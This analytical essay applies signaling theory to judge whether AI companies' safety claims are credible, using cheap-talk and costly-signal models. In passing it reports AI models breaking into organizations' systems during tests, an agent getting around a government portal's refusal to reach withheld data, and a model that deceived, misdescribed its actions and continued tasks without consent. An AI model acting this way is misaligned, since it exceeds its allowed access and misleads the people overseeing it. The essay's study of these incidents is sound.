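# Cheap Talk and Costly Signals in AI Executives' Safety Claims

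## The problem of judging a company's word on safety

Chief executives of companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence say in essays, interviews and testimony that their companies take its dangers seriously, but few people in their audience can check. Signaling theory, which began in economics and is also used in political science, studies how a party with private information can make itself believed by a party without it. Applied to AI companies, the theory distinguishes safety claims that reveal little, because a company would make them whatever its intentions, from claims that a company would make only if it meant to act on them.

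On 30 November 2026, two of the best-known developers made such claims within hours of each other. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, the company he heads, had delayed the start of pretraining (the long first stage of building a model) for its next model from November to January.

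Outsiders can learn little from OpenAI's promise alone. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so OpenAI gives up nothing today by promising not to build the wrong kind, and a company that never intended to slow down could just as easily make the same promise. Altman and Brockman did propose limits on how far AI may surpass people. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, drawing on The Next Web, pointed out that they did not say where the first limit would lie, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduced.

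Anthropic's delay is more informative because it has dates and Amodei gave a reason to think it hurts the company. According to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By his account, no particular incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will wait longer if the safety work has not progressed enough by January. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to security, monitoring and alignment (making a model behave as its makers intend), with more than 100 to follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

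Still, the public has only Amodei's word that November was the plan. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that smaller in-house research continues during the delay, and Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Investors did not treat the news as a heavy loss either. Anthropic had listed on the stock market eleven days earlier, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the essay came out. The rise is weak evidence in any direction, because the essay also carried other news, including how much faster the company now writes its own software with Claude, its model.

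This contrast between two kinds of claim does not rank the two companies. OpenAI has also taken actions. It says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) covered its decision not to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic has also made many claims that nobody could check. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit" and had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gave no figure for the fraction.

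### What outsiders cannot see

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare sum up what economists look at in such cases as "who knows what when". An AI company knows its budgets, how many people work on safety and how much computing power they get, how a model did in tests before launch, and which staff warnings management overruled. Outsiders know what the company publishes, what employees leak and what goes wrong in public.

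In May 2026 Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test of its hacking ability. Google reported this on 18 September, only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Customers choosing between Gemini and a rival product over the summer did not know about the break-ins, whether or not Google's managers did.

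A company's knowledge of itself is also incomplete. Anthropic staff had to go through 141,000 test runs to establish that Claude had hacked three organizations, which Anthropic declined to name. In July, Hugging Face, an AI startup, detected an intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. Companies usually know more than outsiders about what their AI has done, but not always.

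Several groups have to act on this thin evidence, and they want to know different things:

- A customer decides whether to trust the product with its data and its work.
- A regulator decides whether voluntary measures will do or whether the matter needs a law.
- An investor may fear too much caution as easily as too little.
- A recruit with two offers may care which employer would listen to a warning.
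- A rival wants to know whether it can afford to slow down.

Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that competitors are among those who would gain from believable safety claims, because a company that knows its rivals take precautions does not need to cut corners to keep up. OpenAI says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

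Amodei says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but objects that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite the practice whether or not it influenced their decision. Rivals then get a false impression of what recruits want.

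### Sender, receiver and type

In signaling theory, the sender is the party that makes a claim, here a company or its chief executive, and the receiver is the party that must decide whether to believe it. The sender's type is the hidden fact that the receiver wants to learn, here whether the company gives safety high or low priority. Real companies fall along a range, but assuming only two types simplifies the reasoning.

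*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard example, with applicants and employers in the roles that later economists call senders and receivers. An employer cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be. Suppose that some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Education costs the less productive applicants more, in money and in strain, so that *y* units cost them *y* but cost the more productive only *y*/2. Now let the employer pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who got the education would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and does better to skip it and take 1. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by getting it, and so does better than by taking 1. The employer's belief that educated applicants are worth 2 is therefore correct, although education made nobody more productive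 in this example. Any threshold between 1 and 2 gives the same result. The signal works because education costs the two types different amounts, and every costly signal depends on some such difference.

AI companies differ somewhat from the job applicants in Spence's model. His employer learns how productive people are some time after hiring them and corrects the next round of wage offers. The receiver of a safety claim may never learn what the company would have given up for safety, or may learn it from an accident, so mistaken beliefs about AI companies can last much longer than mistaken beliefs about new hires. But Spence assumed that applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for accuracy, whereas Altman and Amodei address the same receivers month after month. They have a reputation to protect, which gives their words a little more weight than a stranger's.

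### Priority, competence, results and sincerity

A company's safety priority is how much money, staff, computing power, time or revenue it would give up to reduce the risks of its models. If a company has never had to choose between a launch date and a safety test, its record will look the same whether its priority is high or low. A single choice doesn't settle the matter either, because priority is a tendency and one act is only a sample of it. In Zvi's reading, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term sacrifice, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no real choice, which outsiders cannot easily spot.

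Safety priority is easy to confuse with safety competence, which is how well a company turns the resources it spends into lower risk. A company can spend heavily on methods that do not work, while another can do fairly well on a small budget by copying what others publish.

Bad safety results, meaning harmful things a company's models actually do, are some evidence that the company gives safety low priority. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. These incidents don't show that the four companies care equally little about safety. Meta attributed its case to a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular, an outside security firm, and Anthropic announced its three cases after searching its own records. A company that never searched would have fewer cases to report, so an outsider has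 to allow for how hard each company looked and how much it chose to disclose.

An executive's sincerity does not by itself determine how much a company spends on safety. Altman may have meant it when he wrote that he loves technological acceleration "but I love people more", but investors, deputies, rivals and the need to pay for computing power also affect OpenAI's budget. A sincere executive can spend little on safety after concluding that the company must first stay in the lead, while a cynical one can spend a great deal because customers, recruits or the law demand it.

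Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy relies on "market-like forces" to spread responsible practices to the rest of the industry, and it would work even on a chief executive who privately thought those practices a waste of time. If he is right that these forces are strong, a company's adoption of a safety practice reveals rather little about its chief executive's convictions. For most purposes this need not matter to the receiver, since money buys the same tests whatever the motive. But a cynic will probably stop spending when the pressure lifts, so a receiver who wants to predict next year's conduct has to ask why the company is spending money on safety this year.

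### The companies and what they mean by safety

Ten companies make most of the claims at issue, five under American ownership and five Chinese.

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Altman is its chief executive.
- Anthropic makes Claude. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and its stock market debut in November 2026 raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record.
- Google DeepMind, with its headquarters in London, is Google's AI laboratory and makes Gemini. Its safety spending sits inside the accounts of a much larger parent.
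- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes the Muse models.
- xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and makes Grok.
- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded. It publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run them.
- Z.ai, which used to call itself Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models.
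- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models.
- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes Kimi.
- MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes models for text, speech and video.

AI executives do not all mean the same thing by "safety". Amodei's September list of risks includes loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Altman's November post is about control, meaning whether people can monitor a model and whether its aims match theirs. The usual Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both "safety" and "security". Chinese rules on generative AI also hold providers responsible for content that the state forbids, so a Chinese executive who speaks of *anquan* may be thinking of rogue models, data protection or censorship. Counting how often American and Chinese executives use their words for safety would therefore compare different things.

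Published scores are an imperfect shortcut for judging a company's commitment to safety. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, graded nine companies in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Those three are American, Chinese and French, which does not suggest a simple national divide. The seven reviewers worked largely from public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, so the grades reflect competence, results and willingness to talk as well as the priority a company gives safety. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral also objected that the method penalizes companies that publish their weights, and DeepSeek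 could make the same objection.

Researchers studying greenwashing, where companies' environmental claims outrun their conduct, have run into a similar problem. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026), in *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, measured the gap between disclosure and emissions at 200 large European firms. Under one agency's rating, membership of a flagship stock index was associated with a wider gap. When they replaced that rating with another agency's for the same firms, the association disappeared, but the link between renewable energy use and a narrower gap remained. The sample covers four industries in a single year, so it proves nothing about AI, but it does give a reason to be wary of relying on any one rating.

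Their paper also uses a typology that treats talk and conduct as separate scales. A firm can score high or low on each, and all four combinations are possible for an AI company, including doing a great deal while saying almost nothing. American chief executives generally talk about safety more than Chinese ones, and a listener may be inclined to assume that the quiet companies do little.

Spence distinguished signals, which an applicant can change, from indices such as age, which the applicant cannot. In his terms, a company's home country is close to an index, and what its chief executive says is a signal. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, warns that AI companies' motives may diverge from those of the state where they are based. Beijing's statements on AI therefore do not show what Alibaba would give up for safety, and the same is true of Washington's statements and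 Meta.

Which safety claims reveal a company's priorities, and which would any company make? Do Chinese and American executives talk differently about safety because their priorities differ, or because they face different laws, audiences and rivals?

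## When costless statements still inform

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs the sender nothing to make, nobody can verify it, and it binds nobody. "Safety is our priority" is an example, since any AI company could publish it at no expense and with little risk of being proved wrong. Cheap talk can still be true, and in some situations a sensible listener should believe it.

Wolitzky's (2024) MIT lecture slides, *Cheap Talk*, formally define cheap talk as a message that does not itself affect what either side gains or loses. A company that declares its devotion to safety has the same budget and legal duties afterward, so the declaration can help or hurt it only through how listeners react.

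Cheap talk can be honest or dishonest, because an executive who believes a statement and one who believes it is false can both publish it at no cost. It can also be vague or exact. Amodei's claim that Anthropic devotes a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks is vague, but if he had said 34 percent and kept the accounts closed, the claim would have been exact and still cheap talk. A promise stops being cheap talk once somebody can enforce it. For example, a contract to pay a customer a million dollars for every skipped safety test makes skipping one less attractive. Public pledges fall in between, because breaking one can damage a company's reputation even where no court would step in.

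*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, where a sender can lie freely, as one end of a range. At the other end is verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A false figure in a share prospectus falls between the two because it can lead to a lawsuit, while a false "we care deeply" falls at the cheap-talk end.

### How bias limits what talk can reveal

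In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a free message can reveal when the sender and receiver want somewhat different things. The Crawford-Sobel model is abstract, but it easily fits a company and a regulator.

Suppose a company knows how safe its new AI system is, on a scale from 0 to 1 on which every value is equally likely. A regulator does not know, and has to decide how much freedom to give the company, also from 0 to 1. The regulator wants the freedom to match the safety. The company wants it to be slightly higher, by an amount *b*, called the bias, which both of them know. If *t* is the true safety and *a* is the regulator's choice, the regulator loses (*a* − *t*)² and the company loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)².

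Exact reports cannot stay credible here. If the regulator believed them, a company at 0.50 with a bias of 0.05 would report 0.55 and get what it wanted. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.05, the company would add more, and so on. Coarse reports can stay credible, because when only a few messages are available, any exaggeration must be large. A large exaggeration would give the company more freedom than it wants, since in this model it also suffers if a dangerous system operates unchecked.

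So the company reveals only which interval its system falls into. The regulator, hearing an interval, picks the midpoint. A company that sits exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, which means that its ideal point, the boundary plus *b*, lies halfway between the two midpoints. Writing the successive boundaries as *t*₀, *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, this gives

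*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ = (*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*.

Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *N* intervals the lengths must add up to 1, so *N* times the shortest length, plus 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, equals 1. The shortest interval has a positive length only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) states the same condition as a series of thresholds. Two messages require a bias below 1/4, three a bias below 1/12, and four a bias below 1/24.

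With *b* = 0.05, three intervals are possible because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is below 1, while four would give 1.2. The three lengths are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. With *b* = 0.1, three intervals would give 1.2, so only two are possible, and the cut between them falls at 0.3. With *b* = 0.25, even two intervals give exactly 1, which fails the condition, so the regulator learns nothing.

| Bias *b* | Most intervals possible | Cuts | Regulator's choices | Regulator's average squared error |
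|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.15, 0.65 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.50 | 0.083 |

The intervals are narrow at the unsafe end of the scale and wide at the safe end, so a company that wants to look safer than it is can be fairly precise when it admits danger but must be vague when it claims safety. With a bias of 0.05, the worst report narrows the system's safety to a range of 0.13, and the best report only to a range of 0.53.

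The regulator's doubts also hurt the company. Under these payoffs, as Wolitzky points out, both sides prefer the outcome with more intervals, but the company cannot reach it by resolving to be honest, because the regulator knows it is still tempted to exaggerate. The model does not guarantee the best case either. An equilibrium is a pattern of behavior in which neither side can gain by changing course alone, and there is always one, which economists call babbling, in which the sender's words are unrelated to the truth and the receiver ignores them.

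### Why "safety is our priority" reveals nothing

In the model above, a company with an unsafe system does not want the regulator to think the system is perfectly safe. That limit doesn't apply to the slogan, because even a company that gives safety low priority would like customers, recruits and regulators to think it gives safety the highest priority.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) proves that costless messages fail under this condition. In its model, members of two groups meet and choose between peace and conflict. Normal groups prefer peace if they trust the other side, and bad groups always choose conflict. Before they choose, one side can send a friendly or a hostile message at no cost. If listeners chose peace more often after the friendly message, a normal sender would send it because it wants peace, and a bad sender would send it because it gains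 more by attacking a peaceful opponent than a wary one. Since both types would send the friendly message, the listener would have no reason to respond to it.

The proof concerns conflict between groups, but it relies only on every type gaining from more trust, which is also true of companies when the listener likes caution. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov also claim that tiny costs would restore some information, provided that the friendly message costs bad senders the most. That claim is shakier, because in their construction the sender still does best to attack after the friendly message, and a listener who worked this out would not respond with peace.

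Data on corporate climate reporting agree with the theory. In the greenwashing study by Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, firms that had endorsed a voluntary climate reporting framework, which costs little, tended to have a wider gap between what they disclosed and what they emitted. Environmental capital spending was associated with a narrower gap. Very few firms in the sample had not endorsed the framework, so the endorsement result suggests the direction of the relationship but not its size.

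### When a listener can believe free words

When sender and receiver want the same thing, the sender can reveal everything. AI companies share some interests with the people they talk to, and the bias varies by topic even for one speaker. A company that finds its model can break into a hospital's software has little to gain by misleading the hospital about which program to repair, but it may have much to gain by misleading the hospital about how long it has known. Recruitment is a mixed case. A candidate who would resign in protest after three months is a bad hire, so even a company that gives safety low priority has some reason to be frank in the interview.

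Comparisons can also be informative when general praise is not. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and the buyer will take one at most. The buyer can believe "the left one is better" because the seller doesn't care which one the buyer takes, and hearing it raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. The buyer learns nothing from "both are excellent," which the seller would say regardless. Similarly, regulators may learn something from an executive who says that hacking worries him more than biological weapons, but not from one who says "we take all risks seriously." The effect is fragile, because a seller with even a slight preference between the goods might steer the buyer toward the preferred one, and a company that sells security products has a reason to talk about hacking.

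Repeated dealings give a speaker something to lose. Suppose that a false statement is worth 1 to a company today, and that exposure would later lose it 20 in trust. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the expected loss is 2 and the company does better by being honest. If the chance is one in fifty, the expected loss is 0.4 and it does better by lying. Reputation therefore gives much more support to claims that time will test, such as Amodei's statement that pretraining will start in January at the earliest, than to claims about how much a company cares. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reviews work on reputation and reliable track records as sources of credibility. It also cites experiments in which human senders told the truth more often than the theory predicts, and in which receivers sometimes gave biased messages too much weight.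 So an audience can learn from talk that the theory treats as empty, and can also be fooled by it.

A speaker may be more truthful when addressing two audiences together than when addressing either alone. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, consider a firm that wants bond raters to think it rich and its union to think it poor. Neither would believe the firm in private. In public, each lie hurts the firm with the other audience, so the firm may do best to tell the truth, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

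An AI company might face the same conflict if it wants regulators to think it spends heavily on safety and investors to think it spends little. Suppose one company does spend heavily, and the regulators' good opinion is worth 3 to it and the investors' is worth 1. Saying "heavily" in public brings it 3 and saying "little" brings 1, so it tells the truth. If another company spends little, and the regulators' good opinion is worth 1 to it and the investors' is worth 3, it says "little", which is also true. A public statement therefore distinguishes the two companies, although neither could have convinced either audience by speaking to it alone.

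For this result to hold, the two audiences must want opposite things, and the careful company must also care more about regulators, relative to investors, than the careless one does. If both companies valued the regulators' opinion at 3 and the investors' at 1, both would say "heavily" and nobody would learn anything. In AI, the careless company could well care relatively more about regulators, because a strict safety law would cost it more, so it has more reason to win over the people who might write one. It is also unclear whether investors want to hear "little", since Anthropic's shares did not fall on the news of its delay.

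A second audience can also ruin honest talk, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Their example is a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less frank if the subject will read it. An AI company might similarly admit a weakness privately to a government testing body but say nothing useful about it in public, where customers, rivals and lawyers are listening. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, extended the Crawford-Sobel model to several receivers and found that a sender who uses both public and private messages can convey more than one who uses only one kind. An outsider who hears only the public statements may therefore underestimate how much the testing body has learned.

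### Warnings of catastrophe

Some AI executives say their own technology could be catastrophic. *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, describes Amodei's 19,000-word essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which warns that AI could escape human control, put millions out of work and help people make biological weapons. Altman has issued similar warnings about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities.

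The case for believing executives who warn that their AI is dangerous is that the warning seems to run against their interest. An executive who thought the product harmless would have no reason to frighten customers, and one who thought it dangerous but cared only about sales would keep quiet. In the Crawford-Sobel model, a company biased toward looking safe makes its most precise statements when it admits danger.

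Even if this argument works, it shows only that the executive is sincere, and a sincere executive can still run a company that gives safety low priority.

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, denies that the warnings go against the companies' own interests. In June 2026, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), he accused his American competitors of "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing) and said that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation simply to stop others from catching up. In February he had called the warnings a calculated diversion from what he considers the real danger, the influence of chatbots on how people think and vote. *A cover for the negligence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late September he was telling CNBC that the American safety debate was a cover for rivals' "negligence". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has also warned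 that talk of existential risk may serve as a pretext for rules that strengthen already strong companies.

A warning could be profitable in at least two ways. It can work as an advertisement, because a product that could threaten civilization must be very capable, and investors and corporate buyers want capable products. It can also lead to rules that burden small companies more than large ones. A compulsory $10 million audit takes 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, and 10 percent for a company with $100 million.

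If Mensch is right, the bias has the opposite sign. A company that gains when people think AI more dangerous than it is will exaggerate danger, so its alarming statements cover wider intervals and its reassuring statements become relatively precise. The dispute over whether to believe the warnings is therefore largely about what the companies stand to gain from them, and that gain may differ between audiences, such as legislators and nervous customers.

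Mensch's charge is also cheap talk, and it serves his interests. Mistral sells itself as an alternative to the American companies, and rules on AI might slow it down. ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026) reports that in October he named concentration in two or three companies as the main risk and said Europe would have to import the technology if it did not produce its own. The remedy is a European supplier, such as Mistral. A chief executive in his position would probably make the same charge whether or not his rivals were sincere.

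He does not say that every risk is invented. According to TecnoAndroid's *Mistral AI attacca OpenAI e Anthropic*, he wants companies to monitor and contain AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), but objects to a general slowdown. He blames recent incidents on bad design and supervision.

The incidents do not settle the argument. On 18 June an experimental OpenAI agent collecting health statistics gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal for Medicare data. When the portal refused it some information, the agent found a way around the barrier. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the episode very serious, although the data were aggregates and there was no sign that personal information had been taken. Mensch can cite this as negligence, Amodei can cite it as the kind of behavior he warned about, and both can be right.

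How far a warning should shift a listener's opinion of a company depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the warning is if the company gives safety high priority than if it does not. Suppose, for illustration, that eight in ten leading companies that give safety high priority would warn of catastrophe, and that six in ten leading companies that do not would also warn. The ratio is 1.33, so a listener who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the company gives safety high priority should raise that estimate to 57 percent. If Mensch is wholly right, the ratio is about 1 and the listener should not change the estimate.

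The specific rules that companies support would be better evidence. A company that wanted to shut out small rivals would favor licenses for everybody and resist exemptions for small developers, while one that feared its own technology would accept rules that fall hardest on itself. Altman and Brockman's proposal is still too vague to serve as a test.

Another test is whether an executive gives the same warning to everyone. If he tells legislators that the next model may be uncontrollable and tells corporate customers that it is ready to run their payroll, he is fitting the message to the audience. Share prospectuses and sales material are public enough to compare with testimony, and internal messages that come out in court would be better evidence.

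Warnings could also change with a company's position. At present the loudest warnings come from two of the leaders, while the head of a smaller rival dismisses them. Mensch's theory predicts this, but so does the theory that the people closest to the most advanced systems see the danger first. A change in the companies' ranking would help distinguish the two. If a leader fell behind and then stopped warning, or began to oppose rules it once wanted, that would support Mensch's theory. Continued warnings from a company with nothing left to protect would count against it.

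The content of a warning also matters. Claiming that your technology could end civilization is more flattering than admitting that it doesn't do what you tell it. After admitting in July that Claude had hacked three organizations, Anthropic widened its search to hundreds of millions of transcripts and reported a fourth case, from January. Such an admission is harder to explain as marketing, although it also shows that the agents can hack, and a company that expects to be found out has a reason to confess first. OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it decided not to release, is even less flattering and unlikely to attract buyers. TecnoAndroid reports that in internal tests the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, could misdescribe what it had done, and sometimes carried on with a task without the user's consent.

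## What makes a signal costly enough to believe

A company loses customers when it admits that its model deceives people, and it loses revenue when it delays a launch. Even a large loss does not show that the company prioritizes safety, because a company with little interest in safety would also accept one if it expected to gain more from being believed. An act shows that safety is a high priority only if a company that gives it low priority would lose more from the act, after subtracting whatever it gets back, than it would gain from being believed.

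Suppose two developers, one careful and one careless, each have a model ready to launch. The public cannot tell them apart but will trust any firm that spends three extra months on testing, and either firm would gain 70 from that trust. The delay costs the careful firm 40 and the careless firm 100. The careful firm therefore gains 30 by delaying, while the careless firm would lose 30 and so launches on time. As a result, the public trusts only the careful firm.

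The same three months can cost the two firms different amounts even if each loses 100 in sales. If the careful firm would have paid 60 for the resulting lower risk of a serious accident, its net cost is 40. The careless firm puts no value on the lower risk, so its net cost is the full 100.

| Value of trust | Careful firm's cost | Careless firm's cost | Careful firm's gain from delay | Careless firm's gain from delay | Who delays |
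|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40 | 100 | 30 | −30 | Careful firm only |
| 120 | 40 | 100 | 80 | 20 | Both |
| 70 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 | Both |
| 70 | 80 | 100 | −10 | −30 | Neither |

If trust is worth 120, perhaps because a government contract depends on it, the careless firm gains from delaying even at a cost of 100. If the careless firm's cost falls to 40, perhaps because its model was behind schedule anyway, it also delays. In both cases, a public that trusts every firm that delays wrongly trusts the careless one. In the last row, delaying costs even the careful firm more than trust is worth, so neither firm delays and the public can't tell them apart.

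If the public kept making such mistakes, it would probably trust delays less, which would make copying less attractive. Suppose that half of all firms are careful, and that trust is worth 120 to a firm when the public is certain it is careful and proportionally less when the public has doubts. If all the careful firms and one in five careless firms delay, then five of every six delaying firms are careful. Trust is then worth 100, which is what the delay costs a careless firm, so no more careless firms want to delay. The delay is good evidence that a firm is careful, but not proof. This adjustment doesn't help when careful and careless firms face the same cost, because any amount of trust that makes the delay worthwhile for one makes it worthwhile for the other.

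A signal is therefore useful only if honest senders can bear its cost and other senders can't. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies this condition to AI agents that advertise their abilities to one another. It concedes that the problem may have no solution where nobody can build a credible test or senders can change their identity. AI companies can't easily change their identity, but outsiders have few credible tests of how much a company cares about safety.

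A signal can also stop working when it becomes easier to imitate. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models senders who prove their quality by producing good work and can pay for AI help. Over a certain range of quality, the weaker sender uses AI while the stronger one, who saves less by it, works by hand. This narrows the gap between their costs, and both may end up producing the same work. Long safety policies may be losing value as evidence in this way, if a company without specialists can now get a passable one from a chatbot.

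### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists long worked with two kinds of costly signal, sunk costs and tied hands. Quek (2020) identified two more in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* by asking when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word.

| | The sender pays whatever it does next | The bill depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
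| The sender pays now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs, which the sender recovers by keeping its word |
| The sender pays later | Installment costs | Tied hands, where the sender pays only for breaking its word |

Quek described the four kinds of costly signal with threats of war in mind, and CSET applied them to AI in 2023. Its report defines a costly signal as one for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands well, but a company pays sunk and installment costs whether or not it backs down. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

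A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that would hurt it to break, such as a promise to hold back dangerous models. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Anthropic narrowed a promise of this kind in February. Under the revised policy, Anthropic promises delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic decides whether it still has that lead, so it can end the obligation without openly breaking its word.

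*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) explains two ways the penalty for breaking a promise can work. It may deter senders who don't intend to keep the promise, so that making the promise reveals who does. Or it may be large enough that even an insincere sender who has made the promise prefers to keep it. The public then learns nothing about the sender's intentions but gets the conduct it wanted, which may be all a regulator needs. If the penalty is too small for either, bluffers make the promise and later break it.

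A company cannot recover sunk costs once it has paid them. Examples include the hours Anthropic's staff spent searching old test runs for break-ins and a laboratory built to test for dangerous capabilities. Sunk costs fail as signals when a careless firm gains at least as much from being trusted as a careful one. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find this problem when they ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. An aggressive country gains more than a peaceful one from being left alone while it builds strength, so it will willingly incur the same costs. A careless AI company that fears a strict safety law is in much the same position.

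A company bears installment costs after it sends the signal. By transferring staff to security, monitoring and alignment, Anthropic gives up the other work they would have done each month. CSET also counted Anthropic's early decision to hold back its Claude chatbot as an installment cost, because the company accepted the loss of future revenue. The weakness of these signals is that a company can stop bearing the costs. If managers quietly move the staff back, outsiders may never hear of it. Quek suggests that a sender in this position may need to tie its hands as well, which an AI company could do by signing a five-year contract with outside testers that is expensive to cancel.

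Reducible costs are costs that the sender pays up front and recovers by doing what it said. Quek's examples include bomb shelters, which a government pays for now and which reduce its losses if it does go to war. CSET's example for AI is investment in interpretable models, whose workings people can follow. The developer recovers some of the money through easier checks, but only if it checks its models thoroughly. However, interpretable models may also be easier to repair and sell, in which case a developer that skips the checks recovers money too. Patell and Guest discuss a purer form, in which a government puts assets in escrow and forfeits them if it breaks its word. An AI company could do the same, but the sum would have to exceed what it could gain by cheating, and someone independent would have to judge whether it had cheated.

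Quek also tested how people react to each kind of cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a Country X that threatens war unless Country Z leaves a disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly", and rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
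|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Of the four kinds of cost, only reducible costs were more convincing at a level of 2 than no cost. People may reason that a sender who could have paid 10 and chose 2 is not very serious, and a token donation to safety research could leave the same impression. Installment costs did worst, since even a cost of 10 did not raise belief significantly above the costless threat, which suggests that people discount future payments.

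The four experiments are hard to compare closely because ratings of the costless threat ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how Quek worded it, and reducible costs started from the lowest point. At a cost of 10, reducible costs and tied hands scored almost the same. The ratings also measure what the public believes about an imaginary war, and people can be wrong about what a cost proves.

### Other things that look like costly signals

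Verifiable disclosure persuades because the sender cannot fake it. An audited figure for safety spending might cost very little to publish and still tell the public a great deal. Sawada and colleagues show that a cheap signal can also be informative if the sender commits to a rule for sending it before knowing the facts. For example, before testing starts, a developer could give an outside laboratory the right to publish a pass or a fail. People could then believe the result because the developer would no longer control what is published.

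An index can also be informative, although the sender cannot change it. Anthropic's origins at OpenAI, whatever they cost, may be evidence of its priorities, but only if careful companies are more likely than careless ones to have such a history.

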